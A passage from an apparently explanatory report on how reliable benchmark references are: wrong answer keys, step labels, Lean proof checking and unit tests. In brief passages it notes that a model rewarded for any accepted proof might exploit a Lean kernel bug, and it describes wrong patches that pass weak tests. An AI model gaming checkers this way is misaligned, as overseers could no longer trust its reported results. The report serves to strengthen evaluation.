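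| UGPhysics | 22 of 100, all failed by the model | 18 | at least 18% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 of 100, all failed by the model | 26 | at least 26% |
| HLE-Physics | 98 of 202, all failed by the model | 86 | at least 43% |
| CritPt | 56 of 70, regardless of the model's answer | 21 | 38% of those reviewed |
| CMT-Benchmark | all 50 | 30 | 60% |

Some of the defects are plain mistakes. An HLE-Physics question asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where each θ is the angle between two stars. The key is −√2, but a cosine never exceeds 1, so the ratio can't be negative. The correct answer is 2 − √2. Other questions have no single correct answer. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron was in flight but gives no distance or timing data, and its key is 33 nanoseconds. A CritPt problem asks for an energy without specifying which of two common conventions to use, and the results differ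 by a factor of four.

Ansari and colleagues count both kinds as benchmark errors, so the shares in the table are not rates of wrong keys. The distinction matters for scoring verifiers because a wrong key can be corrected, but an ambiguous question has no true label until someone settles what it means. The reviewers also recorded a benchmark error whenever the question or key was defective, even if the model's answer was wrong too, so a benchmark error does not always mean the model answered correctly.

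The rulings themselves may be unreliable. Physics PhD students made them for the four benchmarks on which only failures were reviewed. Before ruling, the students saw the answer key, the model's response and a preliminary review by an AI, which could have swayed them towards the model. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and chose the same category in 71% of them. A third review settled the disagreements, most of which were about whether to blame the benchmark or the grading program. But in 13 of 84 HLE-Physics cases, the two students disagreed about whether the model was at fault. The final count has only 8 model errors, so it depends heavily on how the third reviewers resolved those conflicts.

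The procedure for CritPt and CMT-Benchmark gave the model less chance to influence the ruling. A single specialist reviewed each problem and was asked to outline an approach before reading any reference solution. The specialists could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves. They still found defects in 38% of the CritPt questions and 60% of the CMT-Benchmark questions, so high defect rates aren't limited to cases where students saw the model's answer first.

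### What the corrected scores mean

GPT-5.6 Sol's average score on HLE-Physics over four attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit, in which Ansari and colleagues dropped 86 of the 202 questions as defective. Dropping questions could account for the whole rise. Before the audit, the model averaged about 95.5 correct answers. If all of those were on the 116 questions that remained, its score on them would already have been 82%, without any change in grading. Dropping the questions is legitimate if they really are defective, but the new score is only as reliable as the students' rulings.

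The comparison is cleaner for CMT-Benchmark because the specialists repaired 29 questions and dropped only one, and the grading procedure stayed the same. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. Repairs also involve judgment, since a clarification can make a question easier, but Ansari and colleagues say their repairs only corrected errors or supplied missing assumptions.

The reviewers didn't have CritPt's official solutions, so they solved the problems themselves. Against their solutions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on the 56 reviewed problems before any repairs. Its published score on all 70 was 32.3%. The 14 unreviewed problems can't explain the gap, because failing all of them would only lower the model's score to 66%. Either the official keys or the official grading program must conflict with the reviewers' solutions very often, and it is hard to tell which without the official solutions.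 The reviewers' solutions could also contain errors, and only one specialist solved each problem.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used 50 unpublished research calculations that physicists had contributed along with their own solutions. Each calculation would typically take a leading expert about a day or less. At first, GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, seemed to have got several more problems wrong than it finally did. When the researchers consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the contributors corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every one of those cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

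This is good evidence that the keys were wrong, because the contributors knew the calculations well and were admitting their own mistakes. However, they knew that a strong model disagreed with them. Chandra and colleagues also don't give the number of corrected solutions, so we can't calculate an error rate from the study, though even three would be 6% of the problems. Some contributors had also used AI tools to help solve their problems, so the references weren't purely human.

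### When models agree that a key is wrong

Experts are expensive, so researchers often use disagreement with models to decide which answer keys to check. A December 2026 preprint tested this on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key.

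The answer key was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could resolve. MMLU-Redux, an earlier expert review of MMLU, had corrected 34 of them. Yue and Vance reviewed the other 35 questions, found 29 wrong keys and could not resolve the remaining six. In one case, the keyed answer was that importing an entertainment system from China would lower both US net exports and US output, while the models all answered that net exports would fall and output would stay the same. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the other had a correct option that matched neither the key nor the models' answer.

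These figures measure how well unanimous disagreement detects wrong keys. They are not an error rate for MMLU, since 63 is only 1.2% of the questions tested. Precision was high, at least 63 of 69, but recall was much lower. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 of the 5,406 keys, and the models unanimously opposed only 34 of those, so checking only the unanimous cases would have missed the other 51. Counting the 85 known errors and the 29 new ones, at least 2.1% of the keys were wrong.

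The precision may be lower with fewer or weaker models, because models often make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) applied a similar test with three models to MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions about images. It found 134 questions on which every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option and the key recorded another. Only two models gave a readable answer on 17 of these. When two of the models were wrong according to the key, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the questions. The paper therefore treats the 134 questions as candidates for review rather than confirmed errors. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports hand checks of three questions from GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, which found independent support for a wrong key in only one.

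Flags from a single model can be worse. In November 2026, a widely shared post on X reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. For *In defense of astrophysics*, Durrett (2026) asked an astrophysicist, Paul Torrey, to examine a few of them. The first concerned a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous but the evidence supported it, so it wasn't an error. Durrett concluded that many of the 872 errors were the AI's own. A few checks can't establish how often such flags are wrong, and claims in a paper leave more room for interpretation than a final number does. Still, the example shows why humans had to review the FrontierMath flags before anyone could treat them as errors.

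### What a review of failures can't find

In most of these studies, people reviewed only questions where a model's answer differed from the key. If the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, it is marked correct and nobody reviews it. On HLE-Physics, for example, the students never examined the 104 questions on which the program accepted one of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers. Because these errors go uncounted, the table gives the rates for four benchmarks as minimums. The FrontierMath review and the audits of CMT-Benchmark and CritPt avoid this problem because they didn't select questions by whether a model had failed them.

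A one-sided review also makes corrected scores too high, because it corrects undeserved failures but not undeserved successes. In the run that the students audited, the program accepted the model's answers to 104 of the 116 retained questions and wrongly rejected 4 more, so the model appeared to be right on 108, or 93%. If 5 of the accepted answers had only matched a wrong key, finding and repairing those keys would have lowered the score to 103 out of 116, or 89%.

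The problem is more serious when the aim is to compare a verifier with its human graders. In the earlier example, verifier B outscored a perfect verifier because it shared errors with the graders, and a review of failures does not correct any shared errors. These errors are probably more common in multiple-choice tests, which have only a few wrong options. They should be rarer in TheoPhysEval, where most answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so a model would usually have to make the same mistake as the physicist to match a wrong key. On public benchmarks, a model may also have memorized a wrong key from its training data.

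Choosing which questions to audit by one model's failures can also favor that model over its competitors. Ansari and colleagues selected questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, so on four benchmarks they dropped a defective question only if that model had failed it. A defective question that GPT-5.6 Sol passed and Claude Fable 5 failed would have stayed in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol led Fable 5 by 0.3 points on HLE-Physics before the audit and by 3.0 points afterwards. On PHYBench it moved from last of three models to first, although most of its gain came from better grading. Its final lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro was 0.3 points. These small leads are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

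The obvious remedy is to mix in questions that the models answered correctly, as Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) did with medical examination questions in *From Small to Large*. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 answer keys: 445 from questions on which four leading models disagreed, 107 from questions that all twelve models in the study missed, and 60 from questions that all twelve got right. The researchers shuffled the questions and hid the models' answers. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then examined each flag.

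Of 136 flags, 125 survived, about 4% of the 3,076 questions in the study. None were on the 60 questions that every model had answered correctly, though zero out of 60 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 5%. No clinician ruled on the keys, and if all twelve models give the same wrong answer as the key, an AI auditor may well miss the error too. A control group can reveal shared errors only if the final ruling comes from a source that doesn't share them.

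### From answer keys to step labels

None of these audits rechecked human step labels, and their error rates don't apply to them. In some respects, step labels should be more reliable than answer keys. Someone writing a hard problem has to get an entire calculation right, while an annotator only has to follow a written one. An ambiguous question can also make an answer key useless without affecting whether a step follows from the previous one. At least three annotators also agreed on each ProcessBench label.

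On the other hand, a solution has many steps, and annotators can mislabel any of them. Solutions in Hard2Verify have about nine steps on average. If 1% of step labels were wrong, independently of one another, about 9% of solutions would have at least one wrong label. At 5%, the figure would be 38%. Annotators also agree less often on where an error is than on whether an answer is correct, as the pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues showed.

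Researchers who reuse step labels can also hide mistakes in them. For example, *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) describes PRM800K's labels as "gold" and adds its own labels for different types of error. If a step is sound according to the added labels but a person marked it as wrong, the method drops the sample. This may be sensible when preparing training data, but some of the dropped samples could contain human mistakes, which then go undetected.

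In other published checks, people reviewed step labels made by machines. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers inspected 450 automatically generated step labels and changed 46 (10.2%). In *PRO-Step* (2026), a research team labeled 50 question-answering attempts and agreed with a language model's step labels 84% of the time. Both checks treat the human labels as correct, so they can't show how often the people were wrong.

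Wrong answer keys can also cause wrong step labels. If PRM800K's labelers saw a wrong final answer, they would have had a reason to search correct solutions for errors that weren't there. ProcessBench discards some solutions on the assumption that the annotators missed an error, but in some of those cases the answer key may have been wrong and both the solution and the annotators right.

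## Can proof checkers such as Lean supply the truth?

The experts who rechecked those answer keys could still repeat the mistakes of the experts who wrote them. A different kind of reference is a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows fixed logical rules. It checks formal code rather than prose, so it shouldn't share the errors that human graders and language models have in common. Most current AI work with proof checkers uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013.

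### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics in Lean starts from definitions. The code below defines what it means for a natural number to be even, then states and proves that n + n is always even.

```
def IsEven (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, m = 2 * k

theorem double_even (n : Nat) : IsEven (n + n) :=
  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The definition reads "m is even if there exists a k such that m = 2k". `Nat` stands for the natural numbers and `Prop` for statements that can be true or false. The next line names the theorem and states it. The last line is the proof, or proof term. To prove that a suitable k exists, we must supply one and show that it works, so the proof term pairs the number n with a proof that n + n = 2n. The library theorem `Nat.two_mul` has this equation the other way round, and `.symm` flips it.

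Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of type `Nat`. A small program called the kernel checks, one inference at a time, that the proof has the type the theorem declares. For example, a proof that n + n is even can be a pair consisting of the number n and a proof that n + n = 2n. If we changed the first half of the pair to n + 1, the second half would have to prove n + n = 2(n + 1), and Lean would reject the proof.

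People and AI models rarely write long proof terms by hand. They write tactics, commands such as "simplify this" or "use induction" that generate the term. The kernel checks the finished term, even if a tactic has bugs or a model is guessing. Most projects build on Mathlib, a large community library of definitions and proved theorems.

### What acceptance certifies

If Lean accepts a theorem, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses. We can rely on this only if the proof is complete, the axioms are sound and the kernel works properly.

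Authors can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts as a proof of anything. The file still compiles, with a warning. Authors can also add their own axioms, and a false axiom can make every statement provable. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including `sorry`, so both problems are easy to detect.

Kernel bugs are harder to detect. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The security company used the bug to make a margin-length bogus proof of the theorem appear checked, whereas Anthropic's genuine formalization takes 13 million lines. Lean 4.34.0-rc1 fixes the bug.

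A second, independently written checker reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. One earlier bogus proof passed both the official kernel and a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda, through two unrelated bugs. The kernel bug could be triggered only by bypassing Lean's normal front end, which someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to do by accident. A model rewarded for any accepted proof might find such a bug, so developers should use current versions and more than one checker. The risk is still surely small compared with the error rates of human references.

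The definitions are a bigger concern. If someone had typed `1 * k` instead of `2 * k` above, every number would count as even, and Lean would accept a proof that 3 is even. The kernel can't detect this mistake, because nothing in the code records what "even" was supposed to mean. A formal statement is faithful if it expresses the original informal claim, and Lean does not check this.

### Labeling a test set with Lean

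To label the steps in a verifier's test set, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Write the claim that a step makes as a formal statement, including whatever the solution assumes at that point.
2. Check that the statement is faithful.
3. Try to prove the statement, and also try to prove its negation.
4. Label the claim true if Lean accepts a proof, false if Lean accepts a proof of the negation, and leave it unlabeled otherwise.
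5. Compare the verifier's verdicts with the labels.

Take the cosine solution from the start of this report. Its third step claimed that cos θ = cos(180° − θ) for every angle, and Lean can prove that this is false:

```
theorem step3_false :
    ¬ ∀ θ : ℝ, Real.cos θ = Real.cos (Real.pi - θ) := by
  intro h
  have h0 := h 0
  rw [Real.cos_pi_sub, Real.cos_zero] at h0
  norm_num at h0
```

The formal statement is "it is not the case that for all real θ, cos θ = cos(π − θ)", where π radians is 180°. The proof assumes the identity, applies it to θ = 0 and uses two library facts to derive the contradiction 1 = −1. This establishes that the identity is false, whatever any annotator thinks. The claims in the other three steps are true, and Lean can prove them from facts in Mathlib.

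These labels match the human label for the first error but don't follow the Hard2Verify rule, under which step 4 is also incorrect because it depends on step 3. Lean labels the equation in step 4 as true, so researchers who want to apply that rule have to trace the dependencies between steps separately.

Proof checkers such as Lean leave many steps unlabeled. A formal counterexample proves that a claim is false, but a failed proof attempt doesn't show whether the claim is true or false. The claim may be true but too hard for the prover, or Mathlib may lack definitions the claim needs. Some steps, such as "the remaining cases are similar", are too vague to formalize without deciding what the writer meant.

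The labeled errors are also unlikely to be a random sample of all errors, since claims that are easy to refute in Lean are probably easy for a verifier too. Suppose that 100 steps in a test set make false claims and Lean refutes 30 of them. Suppose also that a verifier flags 29 of these 30, but only 35 of the other 70. Its recall is 97% on the labeled errors but 64% on all errors. Even if we knew that exactly 100 claims were false, we could conclude from Lean's labels only that the verifier's recall is between 29% and 99%.

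Lean's gaps are at least easier to see than human oversights. An annotator who misses an error labels the step "correct", and that label looks the same as an accurate one. Steps that Lean can't settle have no label, so researchers can report how many there are or send them to someone else.

### True claims with wrong arguments

A step contains a reason as well as a claim, and the reason can be wrong even when the claim is right. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Lean can prove that 16/64 = 1/4, but an annotator would mark the step as an error.

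Formalizing the inference instead of the claim doesn't solve this. The formal statement would be "if the earlier lines are true, then this line is true". In ordinary logic, such an implication is true if its conclusion is true or any of its premises is false. When the conclusion is true, Lean can prove the implication without using the earlier lines. In the cosine solution, every step after the third would pass, because the false identity leads to 1 = −1 and anything follows from a contradiction. To catch the student's mistake, someone has to guess the general rule behind it, that shared digits cancel, and have Lean refute that rule.

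The problem extends to whole proofs. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) took the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1 and wrote a wrong proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model instead used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof.

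If a benchmark used this result to label the written proof, it would count the proof as correct and penalize any verifier that spotted the wrong factorization.

Bastounis and colleagues explain why this happens. The model drafts a Lean proof using the written proof as a guide, then revises the draft until Lean accepts it. The Lean proof doesn't have to follow the written argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

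They found similar departures in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a paper along with Lean code, which it described as formalizations of the paper's results. For an equation Nφ = F, one lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of the solution φ up to order m by the derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorems in the Lean code are weaker because they need derivatives of F up to order m + 5. The extra derivative is needed because the formal proof uses a series whose terms shrink like the inverse fourth power of frequency, while the paper's proof uses the inverse third power.

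In another place, the paper bounds a pressure term using one quantity, while the Lean version also depends on a second quantity and reaches its bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim anything in the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. But the code contains no formal proof of the lemma as printed. If a verifier flagged the lemma, we couldn't use the code to check whether the verifier was right.

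They also show that resolving the ambiguities in ordinary mathematical writing, which faithful translation requires, is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No program can therefore translate every possible text faithfully, but this worst-case result doesn't tell us how often translation fails on ordinary proofs.

### Is the formal statement the right one?

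Sometimes we only need to know whether a theorem is true, and a formal proof that differs from the original proof is just as good. The formal statement still has to match the meaning of the original theorem. This can be hard to judge, as a dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture showed in 2026.

The conjecture is about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry. From any countable group, mathematicians can build an algebra of operators called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups can have the same algebra. The conjecture, as Weisstein states it in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, is that if a countable group is ICC and has Kazhdan's property (T), then its algebra determines the group. ICC means that the group is infinite and every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. Property (T) is a form of rigidity. A counterexample therefore needs two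 different groups that are ICC, have property (T) and share the same algebra. A formal version has to define each of these notions correctly.

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found such a counterexample, and it published Lean code. In September, the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the abstract of a rebuttal. Its author had traced the construction through 37,000 lines of OpenAI's code and reported "two independent paths to failure". The author had also formalized both objections in Lean, with no errors and no `sorry`, and concluded that the conjecture remained open.

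So both sides had formal proofs. Unless Lean is inconsistent, they can't have proved a statement and its negation, so at least one side's written conclusion must go beyond what its formal theorem establishes. To find out which, someone has to read the definitions and decide whether they match the usual mathematical ones, because running the checker again can't reveal this.

The conjecture is false regardless of any doubts about OpenAI's code. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, built a different counterexample with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and had a draft by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. Both constructions combine a commutative group D with a second group H that acts on it. The resulting algebra depends only on how H acts on a probability space derived from D, so different combined groups can give the same algebra. In OpenAI's basic pair, one group has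 elements of order four and the other has none, so the two groups are different.

Zhou describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T), and Weisstein credits OpenAI with the disproof. This is good evidence that OpenAI's construction works, but it doesn't show that all 37,000 lines are faithful. Lean played only a small part in resolving the question. Zhou used it to check selected parts of the argument, and the main evidence for the new counterexample is a written proof that other mathematicians can read.

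Faithfulness is much easier to judge when the definitions are elementary. An AI-assisted counterexample that a proof checker confirmed also disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The counterexample is a polynomial map that has a Jacobian determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same point. A reader who knows some calculus can compare this formal statement with the conjecture in a few minutes.

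A formal theorem can also be faithful but cover only part of a paper. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many such spaces. A test set built from these papers could use the Lean proof to label the central theorem, but not the broader claims.

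Unfaithful statements are common enough that large projects plan for them. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures*, a Google DeepMind collection of conjectures stated in Lean, encourage contributors to report and fix incorrect formalizations.

### Who checks the translation?

If Lean can't judge whether a formal theorem is faithful to the original, people or language models have to. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) builds this judgment into a system that formalizes published proofs about stochastic optimization, the family of methods used to train most AI models. When a formal proof gets stuck, an easy fix is to add an assumption or weaken the conclusion. Lean accepts the result, but the theorem is no longer the one in the paper.

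One of their examples is an algorithm that repeatedly moves to a new point using noisy measurements. The published theorem assumes that the noise averages to zero at any fixed point, but the proof needs the same to hold at the algorithm's current point, which is random because it depends on earlier noise. Deriving the second fact from the first takes an extra lemma and a precise account of how the algorithm draws its samples. Assuming the second fact would be easier, but would give a different theorem.

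ProofLoom includes a language model called Judge to prevent such shortcuts. For each new assumption, Judge checks whether the cited passage assumes the fact or derives it. If the passage derives it, the system must prove it too. Wang and colleagues tested the system on 43 recorded obstacles. It diagnosed the obstacle and proposed a faithful repair in 33 cases, and proposed one incorrect repair. Without Judge, it proposed 29 faithful repairs and six incorrect ones. Judge therefore improved the results, but this check still relies on a language model's judgment.

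Wang and colleagues also had people rate the formalizations. ProofLoom's averaged 6.3 out of 7 on textbook algorithms and 6.4 on algorithms from research papers, while the best of six competing systems averaged 4.9 and 5.0. Language models also rated the formalizations and gave ProofLoom the highest average for every combination of model, task group and method tested. This agreement is encouraging, but people and models could overlook the same subtle change to a theorem. A benchmark that relies on such ratings still depends on human labels, though for translations rather than steps.

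Translations may be easier to label, since a short formal statement takes less time to check than a long proof. The difference is smaller when the statement depends on thousands of lines of definitions, as in the Connes dispute.

The same problem arises when Lean checks software, because a proof can only show that a program meets a specification. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for 500 real software issues from a benchmark that normally relies on tests, which check a program only on chosen inputs. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point of the histogram and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an enormous box could be proved correct.

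Claude Opus 4.8 often made this kind of mistake when it had to write its own specifications. Only 56% of them passed an audit, and the others usually failed because they constrained only part of the required behavior. The model resolved no more issues when asked to write a specification and verify its code against it than when it worked unaided. Formal proof helped only when the researchers supplied a correct specification, which raised the share of issues resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%.

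Ma and colleagues also report that the audit rejected 92% of the specifications for unresolved issues and 51% of those for resolved ones. The 56% pass rate implies that 44% were rejected overall, but an overall rate can't be lower than the rate in both groups, so the three figures may come from different subsets of the specifications. The gap between the two groups still suggests that good specifications and working code tend to occur together.

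Ma and colleagues checked their own specifications with mechanical tests as far as possible. The corrected program had to satisfy the specification, while the original buggy program and most versions with a small deliberate change had to fail it. Language models then looked for correct programs that the specification would reject and wrong programs that it would accept. The researchers acknowledge that these checks cannot guarantee that a specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language.

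Benchmark designers could use similar mechanical tests on formal statements of mathematical claims. If a formal theorem can still be proved after someone deletes a hypothesis that the theorem is known to need, the formalization is probably wrong. A formal statement can pass such tests and still misstate the original claim.

### Formalizing published mathematics

Despite these limits, formalization reveals errors that expert readers miss. Across 33 formalized algorithms, Wang and colleagues found 28 incorrect formulas, gaps in proofs and mismatches between an algorithm and its analysis. These affected 22 of the 33, and one led to a counterexample to a textbook corollary. The sources were a published monograph and research papers, so their authors had missed the mistakes, and probably many readers had too.

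Google DeepMind applied the idea on a much larger scale in December 2026. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) reports that the project covers thousands of papers in 42 repositories. Google DeepMind's project page, *Formal Papers*, states that the Lean kernel has checked the formalizations and that they contain no `sorry`. It describes three things as experimental and in need of human verification: the match between the formal statements and the papers, the project's formulations of the major theorems that papers cite, and the accompanying remarks.

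The warning about cited theorems matters when a formalization assumes such a theorem instead of proving it. If the assumed version is stronger than the real theorem, it may be false, and then the kernel's acceptance of results that depend on it is weak evidence that they are true. The warning about remarks matters for scoring verifiers because a remark in a formalization can record that the written argument was wrong.

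Zeilberger (2026), a computer scientist, has confirmed one such finding in his own work. The project found a faulty step in the proof of a lemma in one of his published papers, along with an easy fix. The lemma itself was correct. He thought the mistake and the fix were obvious in hindsight, and he called this kind of project "undeniably useful", despite some sloppiness in the Lean code.

The error had passed peer review. Zeilberger suspects that the referees read the passage a little too quickly because they believed the lemma, which was true. People who label steps may make the same mistake when they know, as PRM800K's labelers did, that a solution reaches the right answer.

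Errors like this one would be especially valuable in a verifier's test set, because they occurred naturally and experts are known to have missed them. But the kernel didn't label the step; it only checked that the lemma, as formalized, is true. The error was found because the formalization needed an argument that the paper didn't supply, and the label became reliable when the author reread his proof and agreed. We also can't infer from one confirmed case how many of the project's other remarks are right, or how many faulty arguments the AI repaired without recording them.

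## What do unit tests and other executable checks establish?

Code is often easier to check than a proof, because we can run it and see what it does. A unit test calls a function with a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. If the test fails and its expected result is right, the code is wrong, and anyone can rerun the test to confirm this. A passing test shows only that the code gave the expected result for that input.

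The function below is supposed to return the largest number in a list.

```
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Suppose a function `largest` should return the largest number in a list, and its three tests expect `largest([3, 1, 2])` to be 3, `largest([5])` to be 5 and `largest([0, 7, 7])` to be 7. The function passes all three. But it starts its search from 0, and no negative number exceeds 0, so `largest([-4, -2])` returns 0, which isn't in the list.

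A benchmark that relies on these tests would label the function correct. It would then count a verifier's report that the function fails on lists of negative numbers as a false alarm, and give credit to a verifier that approves the function. A fourth test using [-4, -2] would fix the label, but only if someone thought to include that case.

Tests can also be too strict. Suppose the fourth test instead expects `largest([])` to be 0. The description doesn't mention empty lists, so a function that reports an error for them is a reasonable solution, but it would fail the test. A verifier that approved it would be scored as having missed a bug.

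The earlier formulas also apply to tests, where h₁ is the share of wrong programs that fail at least one test and h₀ is the share of correct programs that do. For a fixed set of programs, adding tests can catch more bugs and can also reject more correct programs, but it can never lower either rate.

### Tests that accept wrong code

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. An AI agent reads each issue and writes a patch, a change to the code that should resolve it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes the two sets of tests that grade the patch. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The other set passes on the original code and should still pass afterwards. The projects' developers wrote most of these tests to check one particular fix.

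*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to strengthen the tests. The model wrote tests for relevant code that the existing tests didn't run. It then wrote wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 leading agents' patches that had passed the original tests. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

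To resolve one issue, a patch must change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be a string, but the original test uses only the password "secret", which is already a string. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that passed this test but would fail if the password were stored as a number.

We can estimate how such gaps would affect a verifier's score. Thirty agents each attempted 500 issues, and 3,959 of the 15,000 attempts failed the original tests. Suppose all of those attempts were wrong, and so were the 2,184 that failed only the stronger tests. A perfect verifier would flag all 6,143, but only 3,959 of its flags would match the original tests. Its apparent precision would be 64%, while a verifier that just reran the original tests would score 100%.

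However, the stronger tests may have wrongly rejected some of the 2,184 patches. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 issues and found that those for 53 issues required patches to reproduce some peculiarity of the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before reporting the 19.8%. Excluding those 53 issues reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683. Two of the researchers also examined 100 rejected patches and classified each by type of error, most often faulty logic or an incomplete fix.

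An earlier audit, PatchDiff, suggests more caution. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews it along with 32 other studies. PatchDiff ran 877 passing patches and the developers' fixes on the same inputs and found suspicious differences in behavior for 260 patches. Reviewers inspected 77 of these, judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and were uncertain about the other 51. Such differences are often hard to judge because the issue doesn't specify what should happen, as with the empty list. A firmer result is that 68 of the 877 patches, or 7.8%, failed when the auditors ran all the developers' existing tests instead of the benchmark's selection.

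Tests can reveal human labeling mistakes. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 638 patches for Java bugs, 257 of which were already labeled correct. Randomly generated tests contradicted 16 of these labels. Follow-up analysis found that ten of the labels were wrong and the other six were false alarms. A failing test gives reviewers a specific input to examine, which is easier than searching the whole patch for an error.

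Tests written by language models may miss the same things as code written by language models. If a model misreads an issue, it can write a wrong patch and then a test that requires the wrong behavior. In another study that Wu and colleagues review, 50 of the 229 patches that passed model-written tests in a set-up with Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the benchmark's hidden tests, as did 58 of 176 in a set-up with GPT-4o.

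### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited the same benchmark for the opposite error. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention.

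In one task, the goal is to make a tool that draws diagrams of code take account of Python's type hints. The tests import `get_annotation`, a function the developers created as part of their fix. This name does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test can check the patch's behavior.

OpenAI selected tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. But it corresponds to 82 tasks, which is already 16% of the benchmark's 500.

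A verifier can share this kind of error too. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce from memory the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. A verifier that had memorized the developers' fix might reject any patch without `get_annotation`. The benchmark would count those rejections as correct, so shared errors would raise the verifier's score, as they did for verifier B.

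OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each of them. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, while a parallel review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so more tasks may be broken.

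### Checking programs for other kinds of work

Developers also write programs to check spreadsheets, reports and other work by AI agents. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined such programs at Scale AI, a training-data company. They had coding models write 603 checking programs, all of which gave full marks to the reference answers. They then changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 office tasks, which would make the document useless in practice.

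None of the 38 checking programs failed its corrupted document, and 25 gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because the score was a weighted average over many items. If these programs had served as a pass-or-fail reference, a verifier that correctly rejected all 38 corrupted documents would have been marked wrong every time.

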